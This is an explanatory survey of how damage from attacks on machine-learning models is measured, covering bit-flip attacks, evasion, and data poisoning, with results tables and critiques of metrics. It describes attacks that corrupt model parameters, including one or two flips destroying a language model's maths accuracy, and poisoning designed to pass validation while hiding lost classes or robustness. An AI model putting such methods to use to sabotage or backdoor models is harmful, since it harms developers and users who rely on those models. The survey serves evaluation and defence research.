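In 2019, Rakin and colleagues introduced the first progressive bit-flip attack, which chooses flips one at a time, accounting for the damage from earlier ones. Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million stored bits cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the chance rate. When they flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of the network, accuracy fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. On average, a chosen flip removed about 900 times as much accuracy as a random one.

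This attack needs an attacker who can read every parameter, run the model and calculate how its errors respond to each bit. The attacker also needs a small sample of images (256 in the ImageNet tests), but not their correct labels or the training data.

Rakin and colleagues ran five trials on each of four 8-bit ImageNet networks and report the median number of flips that brought accuracy below 0.2%:

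| Network | Stored bits | Flips needed | Flips per billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 13 | 139 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 | 63 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 | 54 |

The corrected loss is practically 100% in every row, so the networks differ only in the number of flips. AlexNet needed the most flips but the smallest share of its bits. The number of flips is usually the better measure of an attack, because the attacker has to produce each one. The share of bits flipped would suit accidental memory errors, since a model that uses more memory will have more of them.

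### An attack with no data

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, assume a much less capable attacker, who can overwrite the stored parameters but has no data and cannot run the model. Their attack changes the signs of parameters by flipping their sign bits, and it chooses which bits to flip using only the stored values. A second version runs the model once on random input to improve the selection. They tested 60 image classifiers, 48 of them trained on ImageNet, as well as object detectors and language models.

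Their "accuracy reduction", AR(k), is the relative prediction loss after k flips, and mAR(N) is its average over k = 1 to N. They report that ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of the 48 ImageNet models.

For AlexNet, they compare the sign-bit attack with the 2019 attack at 17 flips. The last column is recalculated from an A0 of 56.5%:

| Attack | What it needs besides write access | Relative loss | Accuracy left |
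|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | Sample images and repeated runs of the model | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Sign-bit attack | Nothing | 98.2% | 1.0% |

The comparison may not be entirely fair. Galil and colleagues present it as covering full-precision models, but the 99.6% figure matches the 2019 result for an 8-bit AlexNet.

The 2019 attack is slightly stronger here, but it requires images and the ability to run the model. Of the two, only the sign-bit attack works without them. The sign-bit attack is arguably more worrying, because more attackers could meet its requirements and an AlexNet with 1% accuracy is already useless. It also takes much less computation. The work in the 2019 attack grows with the product of the number of flips, the number of candidate bits, the number of images and the size of the model, while the sign-bit attack needs little more than one pass through the stored parameters.

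On ViT-B/16, a larger and newer image classifier, the attack that needs less knowledge did far more damage. Five sign flips removed 99.3% of the model's accuracy, while five flips chosen by the 2019 method removed 30.1%. The 2019 search missed the most damaging flips. Having data does not make an attacker weaker, because an attacker with data can still use the sign-bit method. An attacker with a given level of knowledge can therefore do at least as much damage as the strongest attack that needs that much knowledge or less.

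### Random damage as a baseline

To find the random-damage baseline, a researcher makes random changes of the same size as the attack's and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses. Comparing this loss with the loss from the attack shows how much of the attack's effect comes from choosing the changes well. The baseline is different from the chance rate, which is the accuracy of random guessing and does not depend on the size of the changes.

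If A_R is the accuracy after random changes, the extra relative loss from choosing them is:

(A0 − A1) / A0 − (A0 − A_R) / A0 = (A_R − A1) / A0

For the 8-bit ResNet-18, this is about 99%, even though the random test used 100 flips and the attack only 13.

The random-damage baseline depends heavily on how the model stores its numbers. Rakin and colleagues ruined a 32-bit floating-point ResNet-18 with one bit flip in a randomly chosen parameter, but they always flipped the highest exponent bit, which changes a number's size enormously. If the bit were also chosen at random, one flip would have a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, and a hundred flips would have a 96% chance of hitting it at least once. Researchers therefore need to state exactly what they randomised.

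Galil and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that answered 78% of 50 mathematics questions correctly before the attack:

| Flips | Chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bits | 0% after 2 flips | 70% after 27 flips |
| Highest exponent bits | 0% after 1 flip | 6% after 1 flip |

Choosing the parameters well accounts for most of the damage from sign flips but very little of the damage from exponent flips, even though both attacks have a relative loss of 100% when the parameters are chosen this way.

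### Subtracting the effect of noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) include this baseline in their measure. They attacked three models that classify rows of network-traffic data as harmless or malicious. One, XGBoost, is a conventional method based on decision trees. The other two, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are pretrained models that read labelled example rows each time they make a prediction.

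The evasion attack could change each feature of a row by up to a set limit, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations. For comparison, the researchers added random noise within the same limit. Their "gap" is the attack success rate minus the rate at which noise alone changed the model's answer, both measured on rows that the model initially classified correctly.

With a limit of 0.50 on the N-BaIoT dataset, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of rows and noise did so on 26.1%, a gap of 38.6 points. Noise would therefore have achieved about 40% of the attack's success. The results for TabICL depend even more on the budget:

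| Dataset | Gap at 0.05 | Gap at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 35.1 points | 0.6 points |
| N-BaIoT | 0.1 points | 51.4 points |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's raw success rate at 0.50 was high, but noise did nearly as well. Nassiri and colleagues reasonably interpret this as general fragility rather than a strong attack. A small gap between the two rates can mean that almost any disturbance breaks the model, so it should not reassure the model's owner. The gap also cannot exceed 100% minus the noise rate, so if noise already makes the model misclassify most rows, even a perfect attack will have a small gap.

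Whether the noise and the attack are equal in size is also debatable. The noise is spread evenly between the negative and positive limits, so it moves a feature by half the limit on average, while the attack can move every feature by the full limit. Noise that moved each feature by the full limit in a random direction would be a stricter control and might shrink the gaps.

The attack may understate what a better-informed attacker could do, because the researchers calculated the changes on an imitation of each model. On the other hand, they let the attack alter every feature, so some of the resulting rows may not correspond to any possible network traffic.

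### When random flips do almost as well

*Bit-Flip Fault Attack* compares chosen and random flips in networks that classify items in a graph, using the datasets Cora and PubMed:

| Network and dataset | A0 | After random flips | After chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 81.0% | 81% | 80% |
| GCN, PubMed | 78.3% | 78% | 77% |
| GraphSAGE, PubMed | 76.9% | 76% | 75% |
| GIN, Cora | 64.0% | 64% | 63% |
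| GIN, PubMed | 61.3% | 61% | 60% |
| GAT, Cora | 78.0% | 74% | 51% |

In five of the six cases, the attacker's chosen flips lowered accuracy by only one point more than random flips did. In the sixth, chosen flips lowered it by 27 points and random flips by only 4. The five small gaps are weak evidence that random flips are nearly as damaging in general, because the comparison used the smallest share of altered weights that lowered accuracy at all, and neither kind of flip did much damage in those cases.

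The paper's other results suggest that chosen flips can do much more damage. With the same share of weights altered, flips chosen in GIN's third layer cut its accuracy on Cora to 33%. With 10% of weights altered, flips in GCN's third layer cut its accuracy on Cora to 21%. The paper gives no random baseline for this larger share, where one would have been more informative.

### Accuracy at every budget

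Results at a single budget can mislead even when the comparison includes random damage. An accuracy-budget curve shows A1 at every budget, starting from A0 when the budget is zero. For evasion, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds this curve by searching for the smallest change that fools the model on each input. The curve's height at a given budget is the share of inputs that need a larger change.

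Curves for different models often cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested CIFAR-10 models from several defences. These are the accuracies under attack for adversarial training and for a rival method that trains with a "robust loss":

| Largest change per pixel | Adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
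| 1 step | 62% | 57% |
| 4 steps | 32% | 43% |
| 8 steps | 8% | 27% |

Adversarial training looks better at 1 step and much worse at 8. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget. Leaderboards still have this problem. Scionis and colleagues found that when they measured the overall size of the change to an image, rather than the largest change to any pixel, changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places.

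Dong and colleagues found that the defence TRADES beat another defence, PGD-AT, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, but lost to it at 15%. The larger limit is about 38 brightness levels, almost five times the usual 8, so someone who cares only about barely visible changes could ignore this reversal.

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries while holding the size of the change fixed. This second curve distinguishes between defences whose accuracy falls to zero at different speeds.

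Both kinds of curve depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for attacks. A better search may find smaller changes that fool the classifier, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst possible attack. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and counted the queries they used. When they measured the size of a change by summing it over all pixels, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

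### Averages that hide a crossing

The area under the curve condenses it to one number. If the budgets run from 0 to E, then:

average relative loss = 1 − area / (A0 × E)

The mAR of Galil and colleagues is the same average taken over whole numbers of flips. Scionis and colleagues divide an attack's average loss by that of the best combination of all the attacks they tested. A score of 1 means that no other tested attack did better at any budget.

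An average rewards attacks that work early, but it can hide a crossing. These are relative losses under the sign-bit attack that needs no data:

| Model | 1 flip | 5 flips | 9 flips | 10 flips | Average over 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.2% | 45.1% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 43.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 97.8% | 13.4% |

Measured by average loss, AlexNet is over three times as fragile as EfficientNet-B4, but ten flips damage EfficientNet-B4 more. The ranking of two attacks on one model can also reverse. On AlexNet, sign flips have a higher average loss than exponent flips (43.5% against 36.0%), but ten exponent flips remove 99.8% of its accuracy, while ten sign flips remove 88.5%.

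### The budget needed for a fixed loss

One can also fix the damage and compare the budgets needed to cause it. For a corrected loss of L, accuracy must fall to A0 − L × (A0 − c). With L = 90%, a model that starts at 92% must fall to 18.2% on a balanced ten-class test and 54.2% on a two-class test. This measure can distinguish attacks that all eventually reach the floor, and it is easy to interpret. An attack that needs 5 flips is stronger than one that needs 50 if both attackers have the same knowledge.

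Which model takes fewer flips to damage depends on the chosen loss. AlexNet first reaches a corrected loss of 50% at 6 flips, and EfficientNet-B4 at 10. EfficientNet-B4 also reaches a corrected loss of 90% at 10 flips, but AlexNet takes more than 10.

A strict threshold can also give a strong attack a poor ranking. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) compared 576 evasion attacks and first ranked them by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%. Two well-known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, drastically cut a digit classifier's accuracy with tiny changes but never got it below 1%. The ranking therefore counted their required budget as infinite and placed them below plainly worse attacks.

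Sheatsley and colleagues prefer to measure the area between an attack's accuracy curve and the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget. No single attack was best at every budget. They also add computing time to the budget, as size of change + θ × time, where θ is the weight given to time. No value of θ is neutral, so it is safer to report size and time separately as well.

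A larger budget of flips does not always do more damage. When Galil and colleagues used the version of their attack that runs the model once, seven flips removed 99.9% of EfficientNet-B4's accuracy, eight removed 9.2%, and ten removed 99.9% again. An attacker who can test the model would stop at seven, so the curve for that attacker should show the greatest damage achieved at or below each budget. Without testing, the attacker would not know when to stop, so the curve should show the damage at each exact number of flips.

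### The share of runs that succeed

Many attacks involve chance, so the budget needed varies from run to run. Rakin and colleagues drew a new sample of images for each of their five runs and list the flips that brought each CIFAR-10 network below 11% accuracy. Three of the networks show how the share of successful runs depends on the limit:

| Network | Flips needed in the five runs | Success within 10 | Within 20 | Within 30 |
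|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 7, 10, 10, 12, 17 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-44, 4-bit | 14, 14, 15, 16, 50 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| ResNet-56, 8-bit | 16, 17, 18, 22, 22 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The median for ResNet-44 is 15 flips, which doesn't reflect the run that needed 50. ResNet-44 looks easier to break than ResNet-56 when the limit is 20 flips, but harder when the limit is 30, so their curves cross too.

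A run can also fail because the hardware cannot flip the bits the attack needs. The success rate is therefore more informative than a flip count from a simulation in which every bit can flip. For the same reason, CoarseHammer's success on simulated memory with few flippable bits is a strength.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even if all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 48%.

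## Damage that overall accuracy does not show

Relative and corrected loss are both calculated from overall accuracy, which gives every test input the same weight and covers only the inputs in the test set. An attack can therefore do serious harm while barely reducing accuracy. An attack can also reduce accuracy to chance but leave a model or dataset that is fairly easy to repair.

### One lost class

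Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 classes, and a model classifies 80% of every class correctly. An attack makes the model misclassify every apple image and changes nothing else. The model loses 80 of its 8,000 correct answers, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. The relative loss and the corrected loss are both about 1% over the whole test set, but the relative loss on apples is 100%.

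In general, suppose class i has a share p_i of the test set. If an attack lowers accuracy on that class from R0 to R1 and leaves the other classes alone:

drop in overall accuracy = p_i × (R0 − R1)

The drop can't exceed p_i, which is one point in this example.

Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, measured the effect on real networks. Their attack tampers with the training process so that the network never learns one class. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last column applies the formula:

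| Test set | Accuracy on the lost class | Overall accuracy | Points lost | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% to 0.5% | 97.4% to 88.0% | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% to 0% | 82.8% to 74.4% | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2% to 0% | 60.9% to 59.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A developer would probably notice the first two drops but not the third. The best of the five undamaged CIFAR-100 networks scored 61.9%, a point above their average, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be ordinary variation between training runs.

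Damage to rare classes is even easier to hide. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) changed 48 training labels, 0.5% of a collection of traffic recordings. The resulting network misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings. Dahme argues that losing a class can never lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, whatever the attack, but this holds only if accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall too.

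The loss on trucks may also be smaller than it looks, because the undamaged network may have recognised few trucks to begin with. Dahme does not report how many it recognised. If it had recognised every truck, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall at all. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a network that labelled every recording "car" would have scored almost as well as this one.

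Measuring accuracy on each class before and after the attack would reveal the damage in all these cases. Balanced accuracy helps with the trucks, but it is the same as ordinary accuracy when the classes are equal in size. Per-class figures are noisy, however. With 100 images per class and 80% accuracy, each has a standard error of 4 points. If two equally good models made independent errors, the largest drop among 100 classes would be about 14 points by chance. A fall from 80% to 68% in the worst class is therefore weak evidence of damage, though a fall to zero would be unmistakable.

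Per-class accuracy can miss damage too, because it covers only the images that belong to a class. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, Yuan and colleagues made a network answer "apple" too often. Its accuracy on apples rose from 80.2% to 98.0%, and overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the undamaged average. But precision, the share of "apple" answers that were right, fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. On the full test set, this means the number of other images labelled "apple" rose from about 18 to 110. The comparison favours the attack somewhat, since the attacked network was the best of several runs, but more than half of its "apple" answers were still wrong. A developer also needs each class's precision to catch this kind of damage.

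None of these figures shows how many individual answers changed. In the example with 100 classes, the model had 8,000 correct answers before the attack and 7,920 afterwards. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 80 to 4,080 answers switching between right and wrong. Knowing the accuracy of every class narrows the range only to between 80 and 4,040, because some answers in a class can become wrong while others become right. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that per-class accuracy narrowed the range by 40% to 60% on image tests with at most five records per class. In one of those tests, however, the remaining range was about as wide as the true share of changed answers. Saving the result for each item before and after the attack gives the exact number.

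### Normal accuracy with less robustness

An attack on the model can also leave its ordinary answers alone and make it easier to fool later. Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, showed this on four small networks that they had first defended with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They flipped between 30 and 101 bits in each:

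| Network and test set | Accuracy | Robustness score | Score without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 99.12% to 98.44% | 0.591 to 0.237 | 0.154 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 89.35% to 88.95% | 0.716 to 0.194 | 0.081 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 79.83% to 78.90% | 0.504 to 0.201 | 0.163 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 72.63% to 72.00% | 0.683 to 0.196 | 0.096 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case, while the robustness score fell by 59.9% to 72.9%. Those percentages arguably understate the effect, because an undefended network doesn't score zero. Measured against the undefended score, just as the corrected loss is measured against chance, the flips removed 81% to 89% of the robustness that the defence had added. For LeNet-3, (0.591 − 0.237) / (0.591 − 0.154) gives 81%.

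The score is only a proxy for how easily the network can be fooled. Ghavami and colleagues define it as the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities, divided by the size of the image and averaged over images. A network can become less confident without becoming easier to fool, so a 60% fall in this score does not mean that 60% more attacks succeed. Their sample images did need visibly smaller changes to fool the network after the flips. Measuring accuracy under a fixed evasion attack before and after the flips would have given more direct evidence.

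*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that kind of evidence for poisoned training data. The poison aims to produce a network that passes its validation tests but breaks easily once in use. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs, a ResNet18 was 72% accurate with or without the poison. But the poison reduced the smallest change that the DeepFool attack needed to fool the network from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%.

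The claim of normal validation holds well on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell by a point at most. It is weaker on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where the three networks lost 4 to 7 points, and on CIFAR-10, where they lost 5 to 14. The largest drop was for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 89% | 75% |
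| With Gaussian noise | 80% | 45% |
| Under PGD, at most 1 brightness step per pixel | 71% | 21% |
| Relative loss under PGD | 20% | 72% |

A developer who knew that this network usually reaches 89% would notice the 14-point drop. But most of the damage appears only under an almost invisible evasion attack, which removes 72% of the remaining accuracy. Measuring that damage requires a second robustness test, with the same attack and budget on both models. Even adding random noise to the test images, which is much easier than running an attack, would have exposed this poison.

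### Easy and hard targets

Some poisoning attacks aim to change a classifier's answer for a single image. A successful attack removes at most one correct answer, which lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on a 10,000-image test, so researchers report the average success rate over many targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this average is misleading because some images are much easier targets than others.

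In one experiment, researchers poisoned 1% of the training data to try to make a network give a CIFAR-10 image of a plane a chosen wrong label. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images, which made 900 attacks, and trained the network eight times per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every run and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

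To predict which images would be hard, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They recorded how often each image was correct over all 4,000 network states. Images that the networks nearly always got right turned out to be the harder targets. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 hardest targets by this measure and 93.83% of the time on the 50 easiest. The gap also depends on the attack budget, as these results for images of dogs show:

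| Share of training data poisoned | Hard targets | Easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At 1%, the two groups look the same because the attack almost always works. Differences in difficulty appear only at lower percentages.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which makes sense for a claim that an attack works on any image the attacker chooses. For a defender, the easy targets matter more because they show which images need protection. But some targets are easy because a clean network already gives them the attacker's label, as it did in 1,135 of 9,000 image-label pairs. The researchers removed these pairs from a later comparison of labels, but the 93.83% may include some of them, so it also needs an unattacked baseline.

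Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded on 66% of the supposedly hard targets and 25% of the supposedly easy ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which makes the networks behave erratically during training. Results by difficulty are therefore worth reporting only after checking that the measure predicts attack success on the dataset in question.

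### Useful features in a ruined network

The network that Fowl and colleagues poisoned scored below chance on CIFAR-10, but it had still learned a good deal about the images. Most layers of an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a class. To measure how much a poisoned network had learned, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images.

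With the poison from Fowl and colleagues, this raised accuracy to 69.99%. The same procedure gave 35.97% on a network with random, untrained features, so about 34 points came from what the poisoned network had learned. Of the eleven poisoned datasets tested, six produced features that beat the random ones by more than 10 points, and one produced features that did 2 points worse than the random ones.

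There are two reasons for caution. For some poisons, the useful features existed only early in training, and further training corrupted them, so the finished network was badly damaged. The random network is also an easy baseline to beat. Anyone with 5,000 clean images could train a whole network on them, and the poisoned features are valuable only if they do better than that network. Recovery after retraining is still a useful extra measurement if the researcher states how much clean data it took.

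### Stopping before the damage

Poisoned networks often get better before they get worse. In an earlier paper, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained networks for 100 epochs on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded the highest test accuracy as well as the final one. Four of the results were:

| Poison | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy |
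|---|---|---|
| Their copy of the Fowl poison | 8.15% | 57.30% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 11.64% | 66.58% |
| Four coloured regions, one pattern per class | 11.45% | 24.51% |
| "Unlearnable" noise, a separate pattern per image | 32.83% | 33.77% |

The Fowl poison reduces final accuracy by far the most of the four, and the "unlearnable" noise reduces it the least. But the "unlearnable" noise reduces peak accuracy much more than the Fowl poison does. If clean training gives about 94.6% accuracy, as Fowl and colleagues found, their poison's relative loss is 91% at the end of training and 39% at epoch 8, when accuracy peaked.

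The researchers recommend judging poisons by peak accuracy, because many developers already keep the version of a network that does best on held-out data. This is a good argument if the held-out images are clean. If they come from the poisoned data, they probably contain the same hidden patterns, and accuracy on them may keep rising while accuracy on clean images collapses. Final and peak accuracy are therefore best reported together. However, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) still evaluates its poison by final accuracy alone, which falls from 95.12% to 28.12%, a relative loss of 70%.

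### A later check on both findings

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, looked at training itself rather than at accuracy. They nudged a network's parameters slightly and measured how much the training loss could change. Parameters with a large effect counted as "learnable". Their "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters during poisoned training divided by the number during clean training, so a low value means that the poison has nearly stopped learning. The table sets their CIFAR-10 results beside the accuracy recovered in the 2023 study with a new last layer:

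| Poison | Test accuracy | Unlearnable distance | Recovered accuracy (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 11.98% | 0.157 | 47.70% |
| EM | 26.52% | 0.187 | 39.56% |
| LSP | 10.23% | 0.343 | 43.31% |
| REM | 30.26% | 0.464 | 41.02% |
| TAP (the Fowl poison) | 29.85% | 1.639 | 69.99% |

REM and TAP left almost the same test accuracy, but the other two measures differ clearly between them. This supports the 2023 finding that a network can learn a lot even when its accuracy is low. OPS has the lowest distance but the second-highest recovery, so neither measure can replace the other. Ye and colleagues interpret TAP's high value as continuous learning of wrong features, but the 2023 result suggests that the features were largely sound and the network had attached them to the wrong classes.

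On early stopping, Ye and colleagues found that a small model trained on poisoned data first approached a good solution and then moved away from it, which fits the peak in accuracy. They argue that peak and final accuracy alone are not enough to explain why poisons work. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine peak accuracy as a measure of damage.

They also report that poisons barely harmed networks learning several tasks at once, such as classifying scenes and estimating depth. This is weaker evidence for hidden features, because classification in those networks barely got worse either, which means the poison had failed.

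A poison can fail in the same way when the network has already learned from other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a method called TUE. The network reached 10.67% accuracy when training started from random parameters and 82.72% when it started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network reached 84.10% when trained on clean data, so the poison caused a corrected loss of 2%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) attributes similar failures to the pretrained early layers, which filter out most of the poison's fine patterns if training leaves those layers unchanged.

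Li and colleagues also designed a stronger poison that limited the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%, a corrected loss of 94%. Heavily compressing the poisoned training images as JPEGs raised accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed by the same amount. The loss measured for a poison therefore applies only to the training method used, so testing a second method is worthwhile before calling the data useless.

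### Does it matter what the model still knows?

When bit flips ruin a classifier already in service, the accuracy of its predictions measures the harm to users until someone repairs it. Users who receive only the predictions are worse off when those are wrong, regardless of what a researcher could recover from the model's hidden features with 5,000 clean images.

The reply is much less convincing for poisoning. A developer who tests a new network and finds 8% accuracy will not release it, so users never receive its predictions. The attack harms the developer instead, and how much depends heavily on whether the remedy is to stop training at epoch 8, train a new last layer or collect a new dataset.

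Many of these poisons are also meant to protect data. Someone who owns photographs adds the patterns before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on the images without permission. The owner cares most about what a model has learned from the images, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that low test accuracy may give false reassurance.

The user's point applies even more strongly to the networks whose overall accuracy looked normal. The CIFAR-100 network that lost only 1.2 points of accuracy could pass a developer's tests and be deployed even though it misclassifies every apple.
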